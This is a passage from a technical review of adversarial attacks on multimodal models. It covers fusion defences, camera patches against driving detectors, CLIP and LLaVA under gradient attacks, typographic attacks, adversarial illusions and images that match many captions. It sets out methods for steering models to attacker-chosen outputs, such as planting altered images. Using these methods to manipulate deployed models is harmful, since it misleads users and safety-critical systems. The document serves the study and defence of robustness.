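In all nine cases the repaired model comes within about five and a half points of the oracle. On clean data it gains about one point on kitchen actions and two on film reviews, and loses three on cars. The loss on cars is small enough to accept if the robust scores hold up.

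Training on attacked inputs wasn't enough by itself. Yang and colleagues also adapted two older fusion methods, including one from Kim and Ghosh, and trained them on attacks on single inputs. Under attack, both methods stayed below 15% on kitchen actions. On cars, the Kim and Ghosh version scored under 10, while the other method, which learns a multiplier for each input's features, scored between 41.6 and 57.2. These comparisons favour giving the model a way to leave out an input completely. However, Yang and colleagues were comparing their own method with versions they had adapted themselves, and the Kim and Ghosh version scored only 71.4 on clean images of cars, so it may not have trained well.

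The odd-one-out network was most accurate in the driving task, where the inputs overlap most, and least accurate on kitchen videos, where it also recognised only 66.8% of clean clips as clean. Yang and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, arguing that if the sound and the motion have little in common, it is hard to tell that the frames don't match them. This is plausible, but the driving attacks also had twice the pixel budget of the kitchen attacks, and larger perturbations may be easier to detect.

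It is also unclear how much the network cross-checks its inputs. PGD may leave recognisable traces in the features of an attacked image, and a network could learn to spot them without comparing the image with anything else. One test would be to replace a clip's sound with clean sound from a different clip, which wouldn't fit the video but would contain no traces of an attack.

One experiment replaced the odd-one-out network's learned weights with random ones. Accuracy on attacked kitchen videos stayed at 0.0%, and precision on cars was at most 17.9. Locating the attack is therefore essential for those tasks, but it matters much less for film reviews. With attacked text, the random version was right 63.0% of the time, compared with 66.1% for the trained version and 39.5% for the standard model. With an attacked voice track, the random version did slightly better than the trained one. Most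 of the improvement on reviews therefore seems to come from training the fusion networks on attacks, with or without a working cross-check.

Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler cross-check, which compares the answers that separate models give for each input and looks for the one that disagrees. On kitchen videos, it located between 41% and 55% of attacks, more than the 25% expected from guessing but far fewer than the network that compares features. The features contain information about the scene that the final answers leave out, which apparently helps to show which input was attacked.

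### Costs and weak points of the repair

Yang and colleagues recommend their method as needing less computation than adversarial training of the whole model. On the driving task, it trains 6.8 million parameters and freezes 201.1 million, so it updates only 3.3% of the total. On the film reviews, it updates 4.6%. In the kitchen model, however, the fusion part has 57.9 million parameters and the frozen extractors have only 30.8 million, so training updates about 65% of the model.

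Training also takes more computation than the parameter counts suggest, because the attacks still need gradients through the frozen extractors. If each training attack takes ten steps, as the test attacks do, a model with three inputs needs 30 forward and backward passes to create the attacks for a single update, while ordinary training needs only one per update.

The strength of the attack is a bigger concern. Ten steps of PGD are enough to break the standard models, but surviving them is weak evidence that the repaired models are safe. In *FusionAudit*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 40 steps of PGD on 18 language models that take images. Between 15.2% and 24.6% of the questions the models had originally answered correctly, depending on the type of model, survived PGD but then failed under a different attack.

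The repaired models were tested against attacks that used gradients through the odd-one-out network, which is a stronger test than many defences get. But those attacks only tried to make the final answer wrong. An attacker could also target the odd-one-out network directly, by changing the image until the network identifies the sound as the odd one out. The model would then discard the clean sound and keep the altered image. Ordinary PGD might produce this result without being designed to, though ten steps may be too few. It is unclear whether anyone has since tested the repair with a stronger attack.

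The repair also assumes that only one input is corrupt, and none of the fusion networks leaves out two at once. This is a problem for the driving task because the stereo depth map depends on the cameras. Even physically separate sensors can fail together when they observe the same malicious object. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, describes 3D-printed objects that fooled a camera and a laser scanner together, and a later object that attacked camera, laser and radar.

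Tian and Xu defended their audio-visual model differently, by training it to keep the features for sound and frames dissimilar and rebuilding suspicious features from a stored collection of clean ones. Accuracy on music videos with attacked sound rose from 51.9% to 73.1%, but only against the one-step attack, and a frames-only model would still have done better, at 81.7%. More usefully, they warn that a fusion model can look robust to attacks on an input because it has stopped using that input. One existing defence also scored exactly 81.7% with attacked sound, and they concluded that it relied mostly on the frames.

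### Newer fusion models

Many fusion models for driving now merge camera and laser features in a shared map of the surroundings. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six of these detectors through the camera alone. They used patches, which are printed patterns that cover a limited area but can take any colour within it, so the budgets used so far don't apply.

Cheng and colleagues first find out where each detector is sensitive. They optimise a perturbation together with a mask that controls how strongly it affects each part of the image. The loss is lower when detection scores are low and when the mask is faint. After thousands of rounds, the mask remains strong only where changes reduce detection scores the most. For four of the detectors, these areas were mainly the objects. The other two, both versions of BEVFusion, were sensitive across the whole scene,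 including empty road.

This predicted which patches would work. A patch on the road reduced the mean average precision of one BEVFusion model from 0.824 to 0.353, and of the other from 0.886 to 0.553. The other four detectors were almost unaffected. A patch on the object itself worked on all six, lowering the object's average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156 even though the laser readings were intact. The score of a camera-only detector fell from 0.955 to 0.095, so the laser helped a little, but the six detectors still mostly lost the object.

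Detectors like these normally depend far more on the laser than on the camera. When *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) removed every laser reading, the fusion detectors it tested found no objects. The patches show that this dependence does not prevent attacks through the camera, because an input too weak to produce a detection by itself can still suppress one.

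More recent work has found the same pattern, with large differences between models. *AdvMTO* (2026) optimises the colours and shape of an object together, then tests detectors with the altered object in one sensor's data and the ordinary object in the other's. With only the camera view altered, the score for the object fell from 0.543 to 0.049 in a detector called DeepInteraction, but only from 0.443 to 0.372 in BEVFusion. With only the laser readings altered, BEVFusion scored lower than DeepInteraction, at 0.241 compared with 0.366. Protecting the camera would therefore help DeepInteraction much more than BEVFusion. Zhang and colleagues, whose training method adjusts for such differences, also found that some inputs are much easier to attack than others.

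Outside driving, *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026) used two kinds of chart drawn from the same financial data, so the inputs were highly redundant. Models that processed the charts separately and combined the results late resisted attacks on one chart better than models that merged the charts at the start. Even so, attacks on one of the two charts succeeded almost completely against one of the networks.

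The most encouraging recent result comes from *CAM-VFD* (2026), a detector of AI-generated video that combines separate streams of features for appearance, motion over time and depth. Its accuracy fell from 99.7% to 79.4% under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255 on the appearance stream, a far better result than the other models here achieved. The paper attributes this to how the model combines its streams.

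There are reasons to doubt this. An attack on all the streams at once reduced accuracy only slightly further, to 77.7%, so the two intact streams can't explain much of the robustness. The 20-step attack was also only about five points stronger than a one-step attack, whereas Tian and Xu saw drops of 23 to 37 points on their music videos when they switched to PGD. This suggests the attack wasn't working properly. An attack on appearance alone is also an unlikely threat, because all three streams come from the same video and changing its pixels would affect every stream.

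### Breaking the link between image and text

In the tests described so far, each input had its own evidence about the answer. Other tasks depend on how the inputs fit together. For example, a harmless photograph and a harmless sentence can together form a hateful meme. Vishwamitra and colleagues designed MUROAN to attack models for such tasks by deleting parts of the input that link the image to the text.

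MUROAN's attack treats a model as two steps. The first turns the image and text into a single vector, and the second computes the answer from it. The attack looks for pieces of the input, such as image regions or words, whose removal changes the vector. It then removes combinations of these pieces, starting with the smallest, until the answer changes.

On Pythia, a model that answers questions about images, this attack succeeded every time and removed 1.2% of the input on average. On two models that detect hateful memes, it succeeded in 97.3% and 83.3% of cases, removing 16.9% and 5.7% of the input. A standard image attack that makes small changes to pixels succeeded in 79.8% of cases on Pythia and in 59.1% and 47.2% on the meme detectors, while altering at least 94% of the input. Vishwamitra and colleagues conclude that testing with ordinary attacks on one modality overestimates the robustness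 of multimodal models.

The comparison is unfair because deleting part of an image changes it much more than shifting a pixel by a few brightness steps. The share of the input that an attack touches is therefore a poor measure of the attack's size. In the paper's preliminary test, PGD on the image alone also fooled Pythia almost every time, so ordinary attacks didn't overestimate robustness, at least for that model.

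Deletions can also change the right answer. In one MUROAN example, the image gives no sign that the meme is hateful, and the attack succeeds by removing words. If those words were what made the meme hateful, a model that now calls it harmless may be correct. Counting such cases as successful attacks exaggerates the model's weakness. A small perturbation avoids this problem because a person would still give the same answer.

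Vishwamitra and colleagues then tested whether adversarial training could stop the attack. They generated 247 attacked memes, added them to the original training data, and retrained one of the meme detectors from scratch. It classified nearly all of the 247 correctly but remained vulnerable to new attacks. They take this as a sign that traditional adversarial training is insufficient. But they don't report how often the new attacks succeeded, so the training may have helped somewhat. They also used a fixed set of examples, which a large model can memorise, whereas standard adversarial training computes new attacks against the model throughout training.

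## Image encoders trained on captioned images

When CLIP classifies a picture, it has no caption to check the picture against. Any protection from captions must therefore come from training, which would have to teach the image encoder features that small perturbations can't easily change.

### What the contrastive loss rewards

For a batch of $N$ images $x_i$ with captions $t_i$, let $f$ be CLIP's image encoder, $g$ its text encoder, and $s_{ij}$ the cosine similarity of $f(x_i)$ and $g(t_j)$. The contrastive loss is

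$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model picks the right caption for image $i$ out of the $N$ in the batch, and the second is the probability that it picks the right image for caption $i$. The temperature $\tau$ is learned in training. When it is small, slight differences in similarity become large differences in probability. To classify an image, CLIP uses the first fraction with class descriptions in place of captions. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2024) writes out this step in full.

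The loss depends on the image encoder $f$ only through its vectors for the training images. Two encoders that produce the same vectors for those images have the same loss, even if one changes gently between them and the other abruptly, because no term compares $f(x)$ with $f(x+\delta)$, the vector for a slightly altered image. The network's design limits how sharply $f$ can change away from the training images, but the loss does not. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) addresses this by computing the loss on attacked images throughout training, which is no longer clean training.

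Turning an image vector by a small angle can change the model's answer. Suppose a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.27 with the text "dog" and 0.23 with "cat", and $\tau$ is 0.01. Between these two labels, the model gives "dog" a probability of 98%. If the two text vectors have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, since both describe pets, an attacker needs to turn the image vector by only about five degrees to make the scores equal. A tiny change in the pixels could turn the vector that far even if the encoder matches every training image to its caption.

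### CLIP under attack

In January 2021, a week after CLIP's release, Fort's *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* reported the first attacks on it, using CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. CLIP classified 87.37% of the clean test images correctly. Fewer than 100 gradient steps were typically enough to make it assign over 90% probability to a wrong class that Fort chose. He reported no perturbation budget, so his result shows that adversarial images are easy to find, but not how small the changes can be.

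Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) tested this systematically in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. They attacked the images but not the class names, and measured accuracy on ImageNet and many other datasets. They did this to test a version of CLIP they had fine-tuned on attacked images, but papers on such defences also report results for the unmodified model as a baseline.

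*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) gives baselines for two sizes of CLIP under ten steps of PGD, which can change each pixel value by at most 1/255, or one brightness level. The image encoders, ViT-B/32 and the much larger ViT-L/14, are vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. The figures are average accuracy in per cent.

| Type of dataset | ViT-B/32, clean | ViT-B/32, attacked | ViT-L/14, clean | ViT-L/14, attacked |
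|---|---|---|---|---|
| General objects | 76.7 | 4.0 | 83.7 | 4.0 |
| Fine-grained classes | 71.8 | 0.3 | 84.2 | 0.3 |
| Scenes | 38.8 | 0.4 | 45.3 | 0.2 |
| Specialised domains | 35.9 | 6.6 | 46.8 | 0.3 |

The larger model is better on clean images in every row and no better under attack in any of them.

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, attacked six CLIP models with the basic iterative method (BIM), a close relative of PGD. At 8/255, all six scored 0% on ImageNet. The researchers also searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled each model on each image. The median was about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a quarter of a brightness step, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store.

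Stronger attacks give similar results. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) used AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of attacks. Unmodified CLIP scored zero on 10 of 15 datasets and averaged 2.69%. One of the 10 is PCAM, a medical dataset with only two classes. Random guessing would score about 50% there, so a score of zero means the attacker controls the model's answers, which is worse than making them random.

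By contrast, *Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023) found CLIP more robust than XCiT-L12, a model trained to resist attacks. But the test used only FGSM, which moves the full distance in one step using the gradient at the clean image. It can therefore miss a nearby error that an attack with several small steps would find. In Wang and colleagues' tests, CLIP's ViT-B/32 kept 10.2% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 and none under BIM, a multi-step attack, at the same budget.

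### Captions, labels and images alone

Image classifiers trained on labels, with no defence, also collapse under attack. Testing whether captions make a difference requires encoders that differ in little else. Wang and colleagues come fairly close by pairing CLIP models with label-trained models of the same type, including ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/32. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet in per cent, with a budget of 8/255 for all attacks. The query attack (NES) uses only the model's output probabilities, and the transfer attack (MIM) builds its perturbations on a different network, ResNet-152.

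| Network | Training | Clean | White-box (BIM) | Query | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 76.1 | 0.1 | 57.9 | 47.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Captions | 59.9 | 0.0 | 30.5 | 52.3 |
| ViT-B/32 | Labels | 78.7 | 2.1 | 72.0 | 76.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | Captions | 63.4 | 0.0 | 41.0 | 61.1 |

All the models are near zero in the white-box column, so the smallest successful perturbations are more informative. For ViT-B/32, BIM needed a median change of about one brightness step to fool the label-trained model, roughly four times what it needed for CLIP. The query attack also hurt CLIP more. CLIP's ResNet-50 did better than its label-trained counterpart under the transfer attack, but those perturbations were made on ResNet-152, another label-trained ResNet, and perturbations tend to carry over best between similar models. An attacker targeting CLIP would make them on another caption-trained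 encoder.

The comparison used the same type of network, attacks and test images, but the training data and task differed. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images, and the standard models learned from ImageNet. The standard models had also learned the exact 1,000 classes in the test, while CLIP had to build its classifier from the class names. Some of CLIP's disadvantage may therefore come from lower confidence in the correct class before any attack.

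The CIFAR-10 results suggest that this matters. The label-trained models received only a new final layer for that dataset, so their features came from a different task. Under the query attack, CLIP's ResNet-50 scored 17.7% and the label-trained ResNet-50 scored 1.1%. CLIP's ResNet-101 scored 33.9% and the label-trained one 3.0%. The label-trained ViT-B/32 still beat CLIP's, 87.3% to 61.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is more vulnerable on both datasets, but their figures for the ResNets on CIFAR-10 don't support that.

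An earlier comparison, *Does language help generalization in vision models?* (Devillers, Choksi and colleagues, 2021), also found that CLIP and VirTex, a model that learns by writing captions, were easier to fool than networks trained on labels. It ran 100 steps of PGD on several networks based on ResNet-50. The amount of data doesn't seem to explain the difference. VirTex had seen about 120,000 images and CLIP 400 million, yet both were less robust than a standard ResNet-50 trained on 1.3 million. BiT-M, trained on 14 million labelled images, was about as robust as the standard network. But this test again used ImageNet pictures, which favours the models trained on ImageNet's labels.

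The ranking changes when the encoder feeds a language model. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024) connected four image encoders to the same language model, Vicuna 7B, and attacked the images at 8/255. The table gives CIDEr scores for captions of everyday photographs.

| Encoder | Trained on | Clean | FGSM | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
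| CLIP | Captioned images | 116.4 | 94.2 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| SigLIP | Captioned images | 118.7 | 94.1 | 20.5 | 7.3 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 104.8 | 81.8 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet labels | 101.6 | 69.1 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The caption-trained encoders do best in every column. Under APGD, though, they lead by only four or five points on a scale where the clean models score over 100, and none of these captions would be much use. On VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs, the order under APGD reverses, with all four scores between 8 and 11. Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that CLIP and SigLIP benefit from having seen a wider range of images, but only against weak attacks. Alternatively, a language model may learn to use these encoders more easily because their features already correspond to text, which would also explain the better clean scores.

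The contrastive loss may also matter more than the captions. SimCLR uses a similar loss without any text, matching two altered copies of the same image and pushing different images apart. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (2022) found that SimCLR lost more accuracy under FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack than either a label-trained network or BYOL, which also learns from images alone but doesn't push different images apart. Pushing images apart may therefore be what reduces robustness. However, *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports that MoCoV3, another contrastive method, was comparatively robust, and more robust than label-trained networks, so contrastive training doesn't always have this effect.

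None of these tests compares training on captions with training on labels for the same images, so they can't isolate the effect of the captions. Caption-trained encoders sometimes have a large lead under weaker attacks, such as FGSM or the query attack on CIFAR-10, but they mostly lose it under iterative white-box attacks. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell to zero under BIM. Under APGD, the language model's captions scored below 8 on CIDEr, even with CLIP or SigLIP as its encoder.

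### Why the gains on natural shifts don't carry over

CLIP's reputation for robustness comes from its large gains under natural changes in the data. In Wang and colleagues' study, the CLIP ResNet-50 scores 16 points lower on ImageNet than its label-trained counterpart, but it classifies 35.5% of sketches correctly to the other model's 22.2%. On art and other renditions of objects, it scores 60.5% to 35.1%. On ImageNet Adversarial, which contains difficult but unaltered photographs, it scores 22.8% to 0.8%. This last gap is partly an artefact, because the set's creators selected photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. With the larger ViT-B/16, the label-trained model scores slightly higher than CLIP on the same set, at 50.6% to 49.4%.

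Even image corruptions that aren't designed to fool the model are enough to remove the advantage. On ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as blur, noise and fog, the CLIP ResNet-50 averages 26.7% accuracy, compared with 39.2% for the label-trained ResNet-50.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, asked what causes the gains on natural shifts. A more accurate model usually does better on sketches as well, so they measured how far a model exceeds the accuracy that ImageNet-trained models with the same ImageNet score would reach. If $\beta$ is the trend line for those models, this "effective robustness" is

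$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big).$$

To separate the effect of captions from that of the training images, one study recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet images from the photo site Flickr. It compared models trained on these images with the text to models trained on the same images with class labels. On most of the natural shifts, both sets of models followed the same trend, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

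Fang and colleagues also took 15 million captioned Flickr images that do make CLIP more robust, and trained an encoder on the images alone with SimCLR. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, which gave them labels for about 11% of the images, and used those to fine-tune the encoder as an ordinary classifier. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. Neither changing the prompts nor training contrastively on ImageNet produced the robustness gains. They conclude that the diversity of the images explains nearly all of CLIP's advantage, and that captions help mainly by making it possible to collect such images without paying people to label them.

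This is good evidence, though the models in the first experiment were weak, with at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet when trained on the original captions. A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause an open question. Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the gain may come from test-set images in CLIP's training data. When they removed test images that closely resembled training images, accuracy on one natural test set fell. But they had access to only part of the training data, and the removed images may have been more typical than the rest and therefore easier.

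Fang and colleagues didn't run adversarial attacks on their models. Running APGD on the model pairs trained on identical images would test whether captions affect adversarial robustness. It would take little compute and avoid most of the problems with the comparisons above.

### Predictive but fragile features

If diverse data helps with sketches, why doesn't it help with attacks? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. For two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, they define a feature $\phi$ as any function of the image that gives a number. It is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y\,\phi(x)]$ is positive, meaning that the feature tends to have the right sign on clean data. It is robustly useful if

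$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\, y\,\phi(x+\delta)\right] > 0,$$

where the minimum is over all perturbations within the budget. Some features meet the first condition but not the second. A faint texture, for example, might predict "cow" in photographs from every country and camera, and still be so faint that an attacker can erase it or add it to a picture of a car.

Their main experiment removed everything else that a network could learn from. They took training images from CIFAR-10, chose a random class for each, perturbed the image until a standard classifier assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled. But a new network trained only on them classified about 63% of ordinary test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to predict the class.

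On this account, natural shifts and attacks expose different flaws. Diverse training images teach a model not to rely on cues that hold only in some datasets, such as grass behind a cow. They don't discourage cues that hold in every dataset but involve only tiny differences in pixel values, and clean training rewards a model for using them. Captions may make this worse. To pick one caption out of 32,768, an encoder has to use finer details than it needs to pick one class out of 1,000, and some of these details will be fragile. That last step is speculation, but training on the same data with different batch sizes could test it.

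Critics have shown that this explanation is incomplete. In *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but not others, and training a new network on them doesn't help it classify ordinary images. At least some adversarial examples are therefore quirks of a particular model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that the fragile features are useful for training with labels but much less so for other methods, including contrastive learning from images. This makes it harder to use the theory to explain CLIP, whose training is contrastive, although nobody in that debate was studying captions.

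Fort took his results as evidence for something like the features view. After he perturbed an image of an airplane until CLIP classified it as a frog, CLIP also matched it to "toad" when he replaced the class names with related words. An airplane perturbed into a "deer" matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers". He argued that the perturbed image really does look like the wrong class to CLIP, and that the attack isn't exploiting an oddity of one label. A simpler explanation is that the text encoder gives "frog" and "toad" similar vectors, so an attack that moves an image towards one will usually move it towards the other, whatever features it exploits in the image.

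### Weaknesses that come with a shared space

Putting images and text in the same vector space also creates weaknesses that an ordinary classifier doesn't have. The best known involves written words. Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. The apple that CLIP misclassified as an iPod comes from the same paper. The weakness comes from learning to read, which lowers the contrastive loss on clean data because online captions often repeat words visible in the picture, such as those on a shop sign or book cover.

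Wang and colleagues measured the effect by writing the name of a random wrong class in eight places on each ImageNet test image. CLIP's ResNet-50 predicted the written class for 40.4% of the images, and its accuracy fell from 59.9% to 22.6%. The label-trained ResNet-50 predicted the written class for only 0.03% of the images, and its accuracy was still 68.7%. The largest CLIP model they tested predicted the written class most often, for 50.2% of the images. On CIFAR-10, the writing fooled CLIP's ResNet-50 on 99.4% of images, but these images are so small that the words cover much of the object. The label-trained ResNet-50's accuracy there was only 13.9%, but it rarely predicted the written class, so it was probably failing to recognize the object.

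Pixel perturbations can override the effect of text in an image. In *Pixels still beat text*, Fort describes a picture of a dog that CLIP classifies as a bird because of a sticker that reads "bird". Perturbing the pixels then makes CLIP classify the same picture as a frog.

*Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) describes a broader problem. The attacker picks any target $t$ in another modality, such as a sentence or a sound, and perturbs the image to bring the two vectors together:

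$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, g(t)\big).$$

An attacker targeting an ImageNet classifier can only choose among 999 wrong answers, but here the target can be any input that the other encoder accepts, and the attacker doesn't need to know what the vector will be used for. The paper's perturbed inputs misled systems for image generation, text generation, classification and sound retrieval that relied on two shared-space models, ImageBind and AudioCLIP. A version of the attack that doesn't need access to the model's weights succeeded against Amazon's commercial model Titan. The shared encoder is therefore a single point of failure of the kind Bommasani and colleagues warned about.

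An attacker can also aim at many captions at once. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* describes single images that score highly for a large number of unrelated descriptions, although to a person they match none of them. The geometry of the space helps to explain how this is possible. The loss only requires a true pair to be more similar than the false pairs in its batch, so a good match may have a cosine as low as 0.3. Now take $n$ text vectors that each have a cosine of $c$ with all the others. A vector pointing in their average direction has a cosine with each of them of

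$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)c}{n}}.$$

With $c = 0.5$, this value never falls below 0.7 for any number of captions. An image whose vector pointed in that direction would match every caption better than the genuine photograph does. Clean training never penalises such an image, because nothing like it appears in the data. The paper's search finds usable ones even without access to the model's weights.

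## Language models that take images

In LLaVA and similar models, the image encoder is easy to fool. The language model might use its knowledge of the world and the user's text to detect the encoder's mistakes, but only if some evidence about the scene reaches it by a route the attacker hasn't tampered with.

### From pixels to visual tokens

LLaVA-1.5 resizes each image to 336 by 336 pixels, and its CLIP encoder divides the image into 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The encoder produces one feature vector per patch, but its layers mix information between patches, so a change to any pixel can affect all 576 vectors. The projection layer turns these vectors into the visual tokens, which are the only information the language model receives about the image.

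An attacker can follow the same path backwards. Let $f$ be the encoder, $W$ the projection layer and $H = W(f(x))$ the visual tokens. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla_x L = J_f^\top\, J_W^\top\, \nabla_H L.$$

The last factor describes which changes to the visual tokens would most increase the language model's loss. The matrices $J_W$ and $J_f$, which contain the derivatives of the projection layer and the encoder, convert those changes into pixel changes, so the attack uses the language model's own sensitivities.

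Malik and colleagues compared the visual tokens of clean and attacked images. The average cosine similarity between them was 0.53 for LLaVA with its ordinary CLIP encoder, and about 0.95 with an encoder and language model trained to resist attacks. They conclude that most of the damage happens in the encoder.

An attacker can also target the image encoder alone, without using the language model. Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, computed perturbations of up to 8/255 against the image encoders of three models, then asked the full models for captions. They measured how often the human caption closest to the model's caption, out of all those in the dataset, belonged to the same image. Under PGD, this rate fell from 37.8% to 1.9% for InstructBLIP and from 36.6% to 13.1% for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

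An attack on the image is stronger when it uses gradients from the language model as well as the image encoder. In the FusionAudit tests, Zhang and colleagues found that attacking the encoder alone made 47.5% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's originally correct answers wrong, while PGD through the whole model made 82.0% wrong. The encoder attack moves the features as far as it can from their clean values, but not necessarily in a direction that changes the answer.

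### LLaVA under a weaker and a stronger attack

Malik and colleagues score captions with CIDEr, which compares a caption's words and short phrases with those in several captions that people wrote for the same image. Phrases that appear in the captions of many images, such as "a man", count for little, and rarer ones, such as "double-decker bus", count for more. If $g_n(c)$ is the list of weighted $n$-word phrases in caption $c$, and $s_1, \ldots, s_m$ are the human captions, the score is proportional to

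$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(g_n(c),\, g_n(s_j)\big).$$

The result isn't a percentage, and good captions often score above 100.

The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with its ordinary encoder, on 500 images per dataset. COCO and Flickr30k are captioning tasks, scored with CIDEr. The other four datasets ask questions about images, and their scores are accuracy in per cent. The ensemble is the stronger series of attacks described earlier.

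| Dataset | Clean | APGD, 4/255 | APGD, 8/255 | Ensemble, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 121.3 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Flickr30k | 79.4 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| VQAv2 | 75.5 | 28.4 | 26.3 | 0 |
| OKVQA | 56.3 | 11.7 | 8.1 | 0 |
| TextVQA | 42.9 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 0 |
| VizWiz | 43.6 | 9.8 | 8.9 | 0 |

On VQAv2, doubling the budget of the single attack lowered accuracy by only two points, leaving about a quarter of the answers correct. The ensemble reduced accuracy to zero without changing any pixel by more than the single attack could, so the single attack had overstated the model's robustness.

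The TextVQA results were already a warning sign, because accuracy rose slightly when the budget doubled from 4/255 to 8/255. Every perturbation within 4/255 is also within 8/255, so true worst-case accuracy can't rise with the budget. The attack must have missed more damaging perturbations at 8/255, unless the small rise is numerical noise.

Unlike the ensemble, the single attack uses only one reference answer, which probably explains part of the gap. If the attack lowers the probability of "couch", the model may output "sofa", which may still count as correct. The single attack also runs only at half precision, which can round small gradients to zero.

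A score of zero on VQAv2, like CLIP's zero on PCAM, means that the attacker controls the answers, since guessing would get many of the yes-or-no questions right. In a separate test with 25 images and three target captions for each, Malik and colleagues made the ordinary LLaVA produce the target caption almost every time, though they allowed the attack 10,000 steps.

### What the text adds

The earlier sum of log-likelihood ratios shows why a question such as "What colour is the bus?" can't make up for a corrupted image. If the bus is either red or blue, the question $q$ contributes

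$$\ln\frac{p(q \mid \text{red})}{p(q \mid \text{blue})} = \ln 1 = 0,$$

because people are as likely to ask this about a red bus as about a blue one.

The language model can answer from general knowledge that a banana is yellow without using the image, but that answer will be wrong for a green banana, which is when the user most needs the image. Some questions also reveal part of the answer. Cui and colleagues mention "Why is the cow laying down?", to which LLaVA could plausibly answer "Resting" whatever the picture showed.

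The most reassuring result from Cui and colleagues is on ScienceQA, a set of science questions with pictures. LLaVA's accuracy fell only from 71.6% to 69.8% under APGD at 8/255, while the encoder's own accuracy at matching images to captions fell from 42.8% to 5.7%. As they point out, the text of these questions is often enough to find the answer, so attacking the image has little effect on LLaVA's accuracy.

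On VQAv2, where the image matters more, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 67.4%. The attack targeted the main object in each picture, and accuracy fell most on questions beginning with "What" and much less on those beginning with "Is", "Has" or "Can". Cui and colleagues conclude that the model can still answer questions about content that the attack doesn't target. This is plausible, because a perturbation computed to hide an aeroplane won't necessarily hide the sunset behind it. However, "Is", "Has" and "Can" usually introduce yes-or-no questions, and a model would get about half of those right even without the picture.

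The protection also depends on the attack not being optimised for the question the model is asked. When Malik and colleagues computed the attack against each question and its answers, VQAv2 accuracy fell to zero. But someone who plants an altered image on a website can't be sure what visitors will ask a model about it. They could optimise one perturbation against many likely questions, but that is harder than attacking one.

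Cui and colleagues also tested the effect of adding context to the prompt. When they asked the models to name the main object in an image, they included a one-sentence description of the correct type of object. Under APGD at 8/255, this raised LLaVA's accuracy from 52.1% to 72.6% and BLIP2's from 31.4% to 87.3%.

The description nearly states the answer, so it is unclear how much the models still used the image. BLIP2's results suggest that it used the image very little. When the budget rose to 51 brightness steps, its accuracy with the description rose to 98.4%, slightly above its 97.7% on clean images. Cui and colleagues suspect that it ignored the corrupted image and took its answer from the text. Such a model is safe from attacks on the image, but a false sentence in the prompt would presumably mislead it.

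In practice, the user doesn't know which description is correct, so Cui and colleagues asked LLaVA about 20 candidate objects in turn, each with its own description, and chose the one with the most confident answer. Accuracy under the same attack was 67.0%, compared with 52.1% for the plain question. But choosing from 20 candidates is easier than naming an object freely, and clean accuracy also rose, from 87.5% to 98.4%. The attack removed 32% of the clean accuracy instead of 41%, a modest gain.

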